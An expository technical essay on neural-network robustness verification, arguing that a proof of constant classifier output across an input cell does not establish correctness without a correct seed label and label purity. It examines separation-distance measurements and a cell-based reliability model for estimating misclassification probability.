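# Why a classifier's constant output across an input cell does not show that the output is correct

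## What checking a cell proves and what it leaves out

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as sorting medical scans into healthy and diseased. Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every class and output the class with the highest score. People who want to rely on a classifier need to know how often it will be wrong. One family of methods estimates this by dividing the space of possible inputs into small cells, checking the classifier's output across each cell, and adding up the results.

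An output is wrong when it differs from the input's true label, or ground truth, which is the class the input belongs to according to the task's reference authority. An oracle is whatever supplies the true label of any input. For medical scans the oracle may be a panel of doctors or a biopsy, for photographs it is usually human judges, and in an artificial test problem it can be a formula. Using an oracle takes time and money, so in practice people have true labels for a finite dataset and little else. Some inputs, such as an image of random static, may have no true label.

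### The probability of misclassification

How often a classifier fails depends on what it meets. Suppose a road-sign classifier gets 1% of daytime images wrong and 10% of night images. If one image in ten comes from the night, it gets 1.9% of its inputs wrong, and if half of them do, 5.5%. Software engineers therefore describe the expected use of a system by an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system will meet. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, build the profile into their measure of reliability, the probability of misclassification per input (pmi). It is the chance that the classifier gets the next input wrong:

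$$\lambda = \int_{x \in \mathcal{X}} I\{f(x) \neq c(x)\}\; Op(x)\, dx$$

$f(x)$ is the classifier's output for the input $x$, $c(x)$ is the true label, and $Op(x)$ is the density of the operational profile over the input space $\mathcal{X}$. The indicator $I$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the total probability of the inputs the classifier gets wrong.

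Anyone with a labelled test set drawn from the operational profile can estimate $\lambda$ by counting mistakes. The trouble, as Zhao and colleagues point out, is that a good classifier makes few of them, so a confident claim of high reliability takes a very large number of test inputs. Their alternative divides the input space into $m$ cells:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\, \lambda_i$$

$Op_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the classifier misclassifies an input from that cell. In the running example, the inputs are points in a unit square divided into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

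Cells are attractive because one labelled input, the seed input, might stand in for every other input in the cell. If the classifier is right at the seed and its output cannot change anywhere in the cell, setting $\lambda_i$ to zero still assumes that the seed's label is correct for the whole cell. Zhao and colleagues sample inputs from the cell and count the outputs that differ from the cell's label. A formal proof goes further and rules out any such output.

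### What a verifier returns

Researchers usually check a norm ball, which contains all inputs within a stated distance $\varepsilon$ of a seed. They measure distance in different ways. For images, Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, let every pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses ordinary straight-line distance. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, count the changed pixels and let each take any valid value.

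The property that they check is local robustness: the classifier gives the same output for every input in the region. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define it for any distance $d$. A classifier $f$ is $\varepsilon$-robust at a seed $s$ if

$$\forall x:\quad d(s,x) \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(s)$$

For a cell $C$ that contains the seed, the condition becomes $f(x) = f(s)$ for every $x$ in $C$.

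Testing inputs one at a time cannot show that the output is constant across a region. Deng and colleagues count about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels to change in a 28 × 28 grey image, before anyone picks new values for them. A verifier is a program that covers all the inputs at once. Let $y$ be the class with the highest score at the seed. For every other class $j$, a typical verifier computes a lower bound on the score of $y$ minus the score of $j$, valid across the whole region. If all of these bounds are above zero, no input in the region can give another class the highest score. A bound below zero may only be loose, so many verifiers split the region into smaller pieces and bound each piece again.

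A cheaper method uses the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, a number that limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes. For straight-line distance, Brau and colleagues give the radius within which the output cannot change as

$$\frac{F_{1}(s) - F_{2}(s)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the highest and second-highest scores at the seed. With scores of 2.0 and 1.0 and $L = 1$, the radius is about 0.71. The true label appears nowhere in this calculation. If "cat" scored 2.0 on a photograph of a dog, the radius would be just as large.

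A verifier can return one of three things:

- a proof that the output is constant over the region,
- a counterexample, meaning an input in the region that gets a different output,
- no verdict, because time ran out or the bounds stayed too loose.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call these results true, false and unknown, and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes them as 1, −1 and 0. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns a proof. Szász and colleagues call it complete if it returns a proof whenever the property holds. Brau and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete for common networks, so the worst cases can take impractically long. Le and Cao limited their verifier to five minutes per input.

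A proof also covers only the network that the verifier analysed. Most verifiers analyse a network that computes in exact arithmetic, whereas deployed networks round their numbers. Murray tested the effect of rounding using a certifier that had itself been formally proved correct. For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray's search found no test image whose certificate failed because of rounding at the usual radii. Murray then added large constants to the handwritten-digit network, chosen to cancel almost completely in exact arithmetic. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of them the search found an image within the certified radius that the deployed network classified differently. The search was incomplete, so there may be more. Normal training seems to keep this problem small, but an adversary who controls the weights can make it matter. The text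 below assumes that the proof holds for the deployed network.

### Which label the check uses

The definition of local robustness has $f(s)$, the classifier's own output at the centre of the region, on its right-hand side. Verification papers from 2025 and 2026 often word the property this way, including those by Le and Cao, Murray, Deng and colleagues, and Szász and colleagues. Papers on quite different techniques do the same. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) requires the same label for the original and the perturbed image, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) formulates the query as whether the predicted class changes, and *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) certifies that the predicted class stays the same.

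Stability is worth proving, but some papers make it easy to mistake for correctness. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) defines $y$ as the network's top-scoring class and a few lines later calls it "the true class". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* has the same slip. Its counterexamples are inputs whose output differs from the output at the centre, yet its account of the proof refers to the true class. A reader who sees only "the true class" will think that the proof covers correctness.

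In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) worked on a system that detects faults in reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn a satellite, and sorts them into four types and three levels of urgency. They used the verifier Marabou on two small neural networks inside the system, again checking that the class stays the same as at the seed. On validation data, the complete system assigned urgency level 2 to 14.4% of the type-D faults whose true level was 3. A proof of local robustness around one of those cases would show that the system consistently understates the urgency there. Longuet and colleagues note that a draft machine-learning standard, ED-324/ARP6983, calls local robustness "stability", which is a less misleading name.

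The check can easily use the seed's true label when it is known. Marabou accepts any target class, so the user can enter the dataset's label instead of the network's output. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) defines the property this way, requiring every output in the ball to equal the label $y_0$ that comes with the seed.

Even authors who compare outputs with $f(s)$ usually bring the true label back when they report results over a test set. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which a verifier also proves local robustness:

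$$\text{certified accuracy} = \frac{\left|\{\,s \in D : f(s) = c(s) \ \text{and}\ f \text{ is proved } \varepsilon\text{-robust at } s\,\}\right|}{|D|}$$

$D$ is the test set. *MRCert* (2026) writes out both conditions, Murray reports the same quantity under the name "verified robust accuracy", and Brau and colleagues use it too. The second condition alone can be badly misleading. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input, which is perfectly robust but unreliable. If one in ten test photographs shows a dog, a verifier could prove this classifier locally robust at every test input, but its certified accuracy would be 10%.

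The wording varies here too. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the proportion of the validation set for which a verifier proves robustness, without stating that the predictions must also be correct. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports both the share of all test inputs that are certified and correct and the share of certified inputs that are correct. The second figure was close to 100% for every method, which suggests that wrong certified predictions can be rare. However, the task was to predict an angle to within 10 degrees, so the result may not carry over to classifiers.

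Certified accuracy uses the true label of the seed and no other true label in the ball. Brau and colleagues say that a certificate establishes stability and that no current approach comes close to certifying correctness, because this would require knowing the ground truth when the classifier is used.

### The three premises of correctness

Getting from a checked cell to a correct cell takes three premises. Let $C$ be the cell and $s$ the seed in it.

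1. Constant output: $f(x) = f(s)$ for every $x$ in $C$.
2. Correct seed: $f(s) = c(s)$.
3. Label purity: $c(x) = c(s)$ for every $x$ in $C$ that has a true label.

Then for every such $x$,

$$f(x) = f(s) = c(s) = c(x)$$

and the classifier is correct throughout the cell. Each equals sign uses up one premise, in the order of the list, so the argument breaks if any of them is missing.

Suppose every input in a cell is a photograph of a dog, and the classifier outputs "dog" at the seed but "cat" in one corner of the cell. The output is not constant across the cell, and the classifier is wrong in that corner. A complete verifier will find the change in output, given enough time.

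The classifier may misclassify the seed. Suppose every input in the cell is a photograph of a cat, and the classifier outputs "dog" for every input. The verifier proves that the output is constant across the cell, but every output is wrong. Comparing the output with the seed's label is enough to reveal the error.

**Label purity fails** when the true label changes within a cell. For example, a classifier labels temperatures "safe" or "too hot", and the correct label is "too hot" from 100 degrees upwards. The classifier outputs "safe" over the whole cell from 99.2 to 100.2, and the seed at 99.5 has the true label "safe". The proof of constant output is valid and the seed is classified correctly, but the classifier is wrong on every reading in the cell from 100 upwards. Finding this error requires knowing true labels elsewhere in the cell, which people hoped the verifier and the seed's label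 would make unnecessary.

Learning theorists have known for some years that a correct seed and label purity are separate premises. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) observed that researchers were comparing the output at a changed input $x'$ with three different things: the output at the original input, the true label of the original, and the true label of $x'$. Only a difference from the true label of $x'$ guarantees an error. The other comparisons agree with it under two conditions, "initial correctness" and "truth proximity", which correspond to the correct seed and to label purity. They accept that both conditions hold in some natural settings, such as when the changed images still look the same to human judges, but say that they do not hold in general.

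They also calculated how much the comparisons can differ. In their setting, an input is a string of bits, and its true label is "yes" when certain bits are all 1. The learned classifier uses a rule of the same kind but may rely on the wrong bits. For a random input, changing the output of a rule with $k$ bits takes $k/2 + 2^{-k}$ flips on average. Reaching an input that the learned rule gets wrong takes, on average, at most one more flip than the number of bits in the shorter of the learned and true rules. If the learned rule has 20 bits and the true rule has 2, changing the output takes about 10 flips on average, while reaching an error takes at most 3 on average. Measuring only changes in the output would therefore make the classifier seem far more dependable than it is.

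A perfect classifier can also fail the check. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of parity, where the true label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so a classifier that reproduces the labels exactly must change its output within one flip of every input, and it fails a test for constant output everywhere. The paper distinguishes "constant-in-the-ball" robustness, which compares outputs with the seed's true label, from "exact-in-the-ball" robustness, which compares each output with that input's own true label. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact version but acknowledge that evaluating it requires an oracle for inputs outside the dataset. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) describes the two notions as contradictory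 in some respects.

If the seed is a known original that noise has corrupted, and the task is to recover that original, then the seed's label is the correct output by definition, even if the corrupted input would look like something else. Diochnos and colleagues call this the corrupted-instance view. The pmi is instead defined over inputs as they arrive in use, each with its own true label, and a cell may contain many inputs that are not corrupted copies of the seed.

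Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume that a small enough cell has a single true label (the purity premise), based on an observed minimum distance between images of different classes. Studies in which people gave slightly changed inputs a new label count against this assumption. Whether or not it holds for a given task, simple arithmetic gives the effect of an impure cell on the failure probability.

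### The failure probability of a cell

Let $y$ be the true label that the assessor has assigned to the cell, usually the seed's. Draw an input $X$ from the cell as the operational profile would, and suppose that every input that occurs there in use has a true label. Two probabilities matter:

$$a = P(f(X) \neq y), \qquad h = P(c(X) \neq y)$$

The number $a$ is the chance that the output differs from the assigned label. Zhao and colleagues call it the cell's unastuteness, and it is what their sampling estimates. The number $h$ is the cell's impurity, the chance that the true label differs from the assigned label. The quantity that belongs in the pmi is $P(f(X) \neq c(X))$, and it need not equal either of them. There are four cases:

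| Output | True label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ | $y$ | correct |
| not $y$ | $y$ | failure |
| $y$ | not $y$ | failure |
| not $y$ | not $y$ | correct if the two agree, otherwise failure |

A failure requires that at least one of the two differs from $y$, so its probability is at most $a + h$. It is smallest when the cases in which the output departs from $y$ coincide as far as possible with those in which the true label does, and the output is right each time. Even then a share of $|a - h|$ is left over, in which only one of the two has departed. Therefore

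$$|a - h| \;\le\; P(f(X) \neq c(X)) \;\le\; a + h$$

This is the triangle inequality, with disagreement between labellings as the distance. Gourdeau and colleagues prove a version for whole balls by the same reasoning, since any third labelling must differ from at least one of two labellings wherever those two differ.

Suppose $a = 0.02$ and $h = 0.05$. Among 1,000 inputs from the cell, 20 get an output other than $y$ and 50 have a true label other than $y$. If the 20 all lie among the 50 and the classifier is right about each of them, 30 failures remain. If the two groups don't overlap, there are 70. The true failure probability therefore lies between 0.03 and 0.07, and narrowing that range requires knowing where the groups overlap. An assessor who assumed purity would have entered 0.02, which is below the lowest possible value. The purity assumption gives a value that is too low in this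 way whenever $h$ is more than twice $a$.

Now suppose that a verifier has proved that the output is $y$ throughout the cell. Then $a = 0$, the two bounds meet, and

$$P(f(X) \neq c(X)) = h$$

If a verifier proves that the classifier outputs the assigned label throughout a cell, the cell's failure probability equals its impurity, $h$. In the temperature example, if all readings between 99.2 and 100.2 are equally likely, $h$ is 0.2 and the classifier gets one reading in five wrong. The proof establishes the output but gives no information about $h$. If the verifier has shown only that the output equals $f(s)$ throughout the cell, and $f(s)$ is not the assigned label, then $a = 1$ and the failure probability is at least $1 - h$.

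If inputs with two different true labels both occur in an impure cell during use, a proof that the classifier's output is constant there is also a proof that it will make errors, because a constant output can match only one of the labels. A classifier that gets everything in the cell right has to change its output somewhere inside it, and a complete verifier would return that change as a counterexample. In the temperature cell, the perfect classifier switches from "safe" to "too hot" at 100 degrees and fails the check, while the one that outputs "safe" throughout passes. If no reading of 100 or more ever reaches the system, however, $h$ is zero and the constant output does no harm.

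## The case that cells can be made pure by keeping classes apart

In the temperature example, the constant output did no harm as long as no reading of 100 or more reached the system. Some researchers think that many real classification tasks are like this. A tiny change doesn't turn a photograph of a dog into a photograph of a cat, and pictures halfway between the two hardly ever turn up. If they are right, inputs with different true labels are always at least some minimum distance apart, called the separation distance, and an assessor can get label purity by making the cells small enough.

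The reliability model of Zhao and colleagues depends on this idea, as does the extended version in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021). Both rely on measurements from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020).

### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues asked why classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Some researchers had concluded that this trade-off is inevitable, which would make sense if inputs of different classes lay very close together or overlapped. Yang and colleagues checked whether this was so in four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs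 from some of the classes in the larger ImageNet collection).

For every training image, they searched the training set for the nearest image with a different label. They did the same for every test image, again searching the training set. The distance between two images was the largest difference at any one pixel, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The smallest distances they found were:

| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual radius in robustness tests |
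|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

Any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 at some pixel, about seven times the radius that researchers normally check. The ratio is about three for SVHN and 36 for Restricted ImageNet.

Yang and colleagues removed a few images before arriving at these figures. SVHN contained the same image twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and another image that they considered clearly mislabelled. Removing these three examples out of 73,257 gave the distance of 0.094. Restricted ImageNet had three images that each appeared once as a cat and once as a dog, plus two very noisy examples. With the duplicates left in, the smallest distance in both datasets would have been zero. In each duplicate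 pair, either one label is wrong or the image has no single true label. Removing the pairs is reasonable either way, but the distances are for the cleaned data.

A further test by Yang and colleagues supports the idea that images close to each other tend to share a class. When they gave the images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.737 to 0.231 for MNIST, from 0.212 to 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.094 to 0.012 for SVHN. For Restricted ImageNet it fell to zero, because some images appear more than once. Random labelling often gives different labels to near-identical images that originally shared one. The average distance from an image to its nearest differently labelled neighbour hardly changed, though (0.476 against 0.479 for CIFAR-10), so the true classes mainly affect the closest pairs, which are the ones that matter for purity.

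*OCCAM* (2024) adopts the separation assumption and partly supports it with measurements on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. It compares images by the features that three networks extract from them, using several distance measures, and finds that images of different classes are typically far apart. However, purity depends on the closest pair of images from different classes, which can be much closer than is typical.

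*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) measured 13 more datasets and found eight fully separated. The other five scored between 68% and 97%, where 100% means full separation, because they contained examples with very similar features but different labels. Most of these five had features that had been reduced to yes-or-no values. If a dataset of loan applicants records only whether income is above some threshold, two very different applicants can end up as the same input, and no cell is small enough to separate them. The paper concludes that the separation assumption is "approximately correct" for its datasets. That may be enough for designing decision trees, but a claim that a classifier fails on less than 1% of inputs needs separation much closer to 100%.

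### What separation makes possible

Yang and colleagues call a distribution of inputs *r*-separated if inputs of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. With $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ for the set of inputs whose true label is class $i$, the condition is

$$\mathrm{dist}(\mathcal{X}^{(i)}, \mathcal{X}^{(j)}) \;\ge\; 2r \quad \text{for all } i \neq j$$

where the distance between two classes is the distance between their closest members. They prove that for any such distribution there is a classifier that outputs the true label of every input throughout the ball of radius $r$ around it. The classifier assigns an input to the nearest class:

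$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \ \mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)})$$

If an input $x$ with true label $y$ moves by at most $r$ to a new point $x'$, then $x'$ is at most $r$ from class $y$, because $x$ belongs to that class. Every other class is at least $2r$ from $x$, so it is at least $r$ from $x'$. Class $y$ is therefore the nearest to $x'$, except for possible ties when $x'$ is exactly $r$ from $x$.

The factor of two is there because, when two inputs of different classes are $2r$ apart, the balls of radius $r$ around them can touch but not overlap, so the classifier can give a constant answer in each.

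In the parity example of Gourdeau and colleagues, a classifier with no errors had to fail every test for constant output. The theorem shows that this conflict does not arise on *r*-separated data, where a classifier can be right about every input and also pass the test at radius $r$ around each one.

The theorem assumes separation, though, and the proof gives no reason to think that a particular task satisfies this assumption. A NeurIPS review of *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) valued the paper's experiments but called its theoretical results "fairly restrictive". The classifier in the proof also needs the exact set of inputs in each class. Yang and colleagues point out that a rule that copies the label of the nearest point in a finite dataset is a different classifier.

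They also trained ordinary neural networks on data that included the test images. These networks reached at least 99.99% accuracy on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and at least 99.90% when an attack algorithm searched for errors within the usual radius. This shows that existing networks are flexible enough to be accurate and stable on those images. Because the test images were in the training data, it doesn't show how the networks would perform on new ones.

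In some distributions, no distance separates the classes. Yang and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work in which each class has its own average and the features vary around it in a bell curve. Bell curves have no end, so inputs of both classes occur everywhere and the smallest distance between them is zero. Making the cells smaller would never make them all pure. Yang and colleagues reply that real images don't behave like this, and the gaps measured in the table's four datasets support this. They acknowledge that the measurements concern data while the theorem concerns the whole distribution. They also argue that even if close pairs of different classes exist, they are too rare to appear in the test sets. This amounts to claiming that the impurity $h$ is small, which is easier to defend than claiming that it is exactly zero.

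### Two conditions for purity

Suppose the separation distance $\delta$ is known, where any two inputs with different true labels are at least $\delta$ apart. Two simple conditions follow, one for balls and one for cells.

A ball around a labelled seed is pure if its radius is less than $\delta$, because any input with a different true label is at least $\delta$ from the seed.

Suppose inputs with different true labels are always at least $\delta$ apart. Then a cell is pure if its diameter (the largest distance between any two of its points) is less than $\delta$, because any two inputs in it are too close together to have different labels.

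The conditions differ because a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ can contain two points that are $2\varepsilon$ apart. This matters for any region except a ball centred on a labelled seed, where each point only has to be close to the seed. Suppose that temperature readings up to 99.5 are safe, readings from 100.5 are too hot, and no reading in between ever occurs, so the separation distance is 1. A ball of radius 0.9 around a safe reading of 99.4 runs from 98.5 to 100.3 and is pure. A ball of the same radius around 100, where there is no labelled reading, runs from 99.1 to 100.9 and contains both classes. A cell 0.9 wide is pure wherever it lies, because it is narrower than the separation distance.

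The cell condition establishes purity without any labelled input in the cell, but it doesn't establish which label the cell has. If an assessor knows only that a cell is pure, and the cell contains no labelled input, it could still belong to any class.

Both conditions require the separation distance and the cell size to be measured in the same way. Zhao and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all use the largest difference in any coordinate, which makes a square's diameter equal to its side. In ordinary straight-line distance, a square's diameter is its diagonal, about 1.41 times the side. For a cell in the space of MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the diagonal is 28 times the side.

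### Which distance the papers call *r*

Yang et al. define $r$ as half the separation distance. Zhao et al. and Dong et al. repeat this definition and add that $r$ is normally three to seven times the radius used in robustness studies. But in Yang et al.'s table, the whole distance, $2r$, is three to seven times the usual radius. For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, $r$ itself is only about 1.5 to 3.7 times that radius.

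The papers that build the reliability model seem to switch between the two meanings of $r$. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues list $r$ as 0.369 and 0.106, which are half of 0.737 and 0.212. In the unit-square example they give 0.004013, which seems to be the whole distance, because they say they found it by calculating the minimum distance between points with different labels.

"Radius" also has a second meaning. Both papers say that the cell radius must be below $r$, but a footnote in each explains that in the unit square the radius is the side of the square. Under this measure, a square's radius would normally be half its side.

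The published example works whether 0.004013 is the whole separation distance or half of it, because a square of side 0.004 has a diameter just below 0.004013. But someone who copies the rule with the usual meaning of "radius" could make the squares too large. Taking 0.004013 as $r$ and 0.004 as half of the side would produce squares 0.008 wide. If 0.004013 is the whole distance, those squares are nearly twice as wide as it allows and could easily contain both classes. Writing the condition as "diameter below the smallest distance between different labels" avoids the confusion.

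### From the distance to a failure probability

Dong and colleagues describe their method as enlarging the test set. They treat each labelled data point as a seed and generate new test cases around it. They use the estimated separation distance as the oracle, so a new case that lies close enough to its seed takes the seed's label without manual labelling.

The unit-square example comes from a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. Each point has one of two labels, which might stand for red and green traffic lights. The assessment has four steps.

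The assessors first divided the square into 250 × 250 cells, choosing a side of 0.004 based on an estimated distance of 0.004013. If 0.004013 is the whole distance, the side is only about 0.3% shorter than that distance.

Second, they estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each cell. They smooth the data points into a continuous density and multiply its value at the cell's centre by the cell's area, 0.000016. This assumes that the dataset reflects the operational profile. Dong and colleagues say this assumption may not hold, because people often collect training data with equal numbers from each class.

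Third, they give each cell a label and estimate its failure probability $\lambda_i$. The rule depends on the data in the cell:

- If it contains data points that all have the same label, the cell gets that label.
- If it contains no data points, the cell gets a label by a vote among the classifier's own outputs.
- If it contains data points with different labels, it is a cross-boundary cell, and the assessors set its failure probability to 1 without giving it a label.

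For a cell with a label, they then sample points uniformly. If 3 of 1,000 outputs differ from the label, the estimate of $\lambda_i$ is 0.003. Both papers state the purity assumption for "data-points" in the cell, but the sampling applies it to every point that it might draw.

Setting the failure probability of cross-boundary cells to 1 is safe, since it cannot be higher. At first, however, the rule applies to no cells. The assessors chose cells smaller than the smallest distance between differently labelled data points, so no cell can contain two such points from that dataset. A cross-boundary cell can appear only when new labelled data arrives or if the distance estimate left out noisy examples. Dong and colleagues say that these cells will be very rare if the estimate is accurate. Where the density is 2, each one adds only 0.000032 to the total, so 50 would add 0.0016.

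Fourth, the assessors combine the cells. They treat the estimates of $Op_i$ and $\lambda_i$ as independent, which lets them multiply the expected values:

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}[Op_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]$$

The pmi for the running example is 0.004891, or about one misclassification in 200 inputs. The plain average of the failure probabilities over all cells is lower, at 0.002982. Dong and colleagues explain that the classifier tends to fail near the boundary between the classes, in the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common.

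They report an upper bound of 0.004899 with 97.5% confidence, which is very close to the estimate. Their formula gives this bound only if 0.000004, which they list as the variance, is really the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the bound should be about 0.0088. Either bound accounts for uncertainty from sampling the cells and estimating the operational profile, but not for the possibility that some cells are impure.

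The same classifier got 1.8% of test points wrong, more than three times the estimated pmi. If the test points come from the operational profile, the test error is also an estimate of the pmi, so the two should roughly agree. Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the classifier is robust. But the cell method may be missing errors because some cells have the wrong label or are impure. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

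Sampling could give way to formal verification, and both papers suggest how. A verifier might prove the output constant over only part of a cell. In that case, they say, the assessor can "conservatively" set the cell's failure probability to the proportion of the cell that the proven region covers. This is the wrong way round. If the verifier proves that the output matches the label over 90% of the cell, the classifier can fail on at most the remaining 10%, assuming that inputs are spread evenly and the cell is pure. The conservative value is 0.1, but the published rule gives 0.9. When the proven part is small, the rule is too optimistic. With 10% proved, it gives 0.1, while the failure probability could be as high as 0.9. The correct bound for a proven share $p$ is

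$$\lambda_i \;\le\; 1 - p$$

The mistake appears in both Zhao and colleagues' version and Dong and colleagues' version. It is probably a wording error, and it doesn't affect the results above, which came from sampling. If the cell may be impure, its impurity $h$ must be added to $1 - p$.

### Images and underwater vehicles

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on two other sets of points in a square. The sparser set had an estimated distance of 0.004392 and a cell side of 0.004. The denser set had an estimated distance of 0.002001 and a cell side of 0.002, so it needed 500 × 500 cells. Halving the side of the cells quadruples their number.

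Images make this impossible. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image had only two intervals, there would be $2^{784}$ cells, or about $10^{236}$. Dong and colleagues therefore evaluate a random sample of balls around data points and take an average weighted by the operational profile. They use these radii:

| Task | Listed $r$ | Ball radius |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.369 | 0.300 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.106 | 0.100 |

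These are about three times the usual radii in Yang and colleagues' table, so the method relies on purity over much larger regions than most robustness checks do. Still, an MNIST ball has a diameter of 0.6, below the smallest measured distance of 0.737, and a CIFAR-10 ball has a diameter of 0.2, just below 0.212. If those distances hold for all images that have a true label, the balls meet even the stricter condition for cells.

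For images, Zhao and colleagues' earlier version instead used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them, and divided the space of compressed images into cells. In that space they estimated distances of 0.1003 for MNIST and 0.1947 for CIFAR-10, and they chose cell sizes of 0.100 and 0.125. These figures can't be compared with the pixel distances because they measure distance between compressed images. To get a failure probability for one of these cells, they averaged the results for many pixel-space balls around samples from it.

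Dong and colleagues replaced the cells of compressed images with one ball in pixel space for each data point, but they still use the autoencoder to estimate the operational profile. The autoencoder also affects the seeds because, as they describe it, they rebuild each image from its compressed form and put the ball around the rebuilt image. People labelled only the original image. If rebuilding turns a hard-to-read 4 into something closer to a 9, the ball could be pure and still have the wrong label. Comparing the rebuilt image with its original would test for this, since the two have the same label if they are closer than the separation distance. People could also check a sample of the rebuilt images.

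Dong and colleagues used the same approach in their underwater study. A simulated vehicle has to recognise six kinds of object, including pipes, gas tanks and its own docking cage, in colour images of 256 × 256 pixels. They chose a ball radius of 0.06 based on the estimated separation distance. The rebuilt images kept the essential features of the objects and blurred the background, which is some evidence that the labels still applied. Before estimating the distance, however, they removed every image that contained more than one kind of object. This makes the true label well defined, but it also removes scenes that a vehicle in real water would meet, where a small change of view could alter which object counts as the main one.

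### What the proponents concede

Dong and colleagues believe that for any real task whose inputs have physical meaning, "there should always exist an r-stable ground truth", meaning that the true label doesn't change within some distance r of an input. They regard r as a measure of the task's difficulty, with a smaller r meaning a harder classification problem. Both papers say that r is hard to estimate and that the best they can do is estimate it from the existing dataset.

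Yang and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their measurements. They suggest that some pictures of dogs may look like cats, and that such pictures are mostly absent from standard datasets, which are "quite clean". They warn that focusing on curated benchmarks "may lead to a false sense of security" and that real tasks will probably be much more complicated. This matters for a reliability model because the operational profile is supposed to describe those real tasks.

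The extended version makes the reliability estimate part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Dong and colleagues write theirs in a notation that breaks a claim down into smaller claims, each with an argument and evidence. Their main argument about the classifier is that the four steps of the assessment were carried out rigorously. Assumptions that need their own justification become side-claims. Label purity is an obvious candidate for a side-claim, with the measured distance and the list of removed images as its evidence. The purity assumption barely changed between the two versions, which both state that all data points in a cell share one true label if the cell's radius is below $r$.

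To correct a poor estimate, they suggest that assessors measure the smallest distance again as more labelled data comes in, for example during operation. If it has changed significantly, the assessors redo the division into cells and update the safety case. Suppose two new points in the unit square have different labels and are only 0.0039 apart. The points could fall within a single cell, and even if they fell in neighbouring cells, the assessors could no longer claim that a side of 0.004 guarantees purity. The assessors would have to choose smaller cells, assign the labels again and recalculate the pmi, previously 0.004891.

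## The case that the true label changes inside the regions being verified

The distances Yang and colleagues measured, such as 0.737 for MNIST, are between collected images, but people can also recognise many images that nobody has collected. From 2018 onwards, several research groups searched for such images close to ordinary test images. Some of the images they found lie within the radii that verifiers use, yet people label them differently from the original test image. A classifier that holds its output constant over larger regions will get more of these images wrong.

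### Invariance examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier's output changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, turned this around and looked for inputs whose true label changes while the output stays the same. They called these invariance-based adversarial examples, or invariance examples for short. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, later wrote both definitions for a limited distance. Take a seed $s$ that the classifier $f$ gets right, and a changed input $x$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of it:

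- $x$ is an adversarial example if $f(x) \neq f(s)$.
- $x$ is an invariance example if $f(x) = f(s)$ but $c(x) \neq c(s)$, provided that $x$ has a true label.

In the temperature cell, where the classifier outputs "safe" throughout, a reading of 100.1 is an invariance example.

The definition of an adversarial example doesn't mention $c(x)$, so it relies on label purity. Invariance examples can occur only in impure balls, and a verifier won't find them because it searches only for inputs where the output changes.

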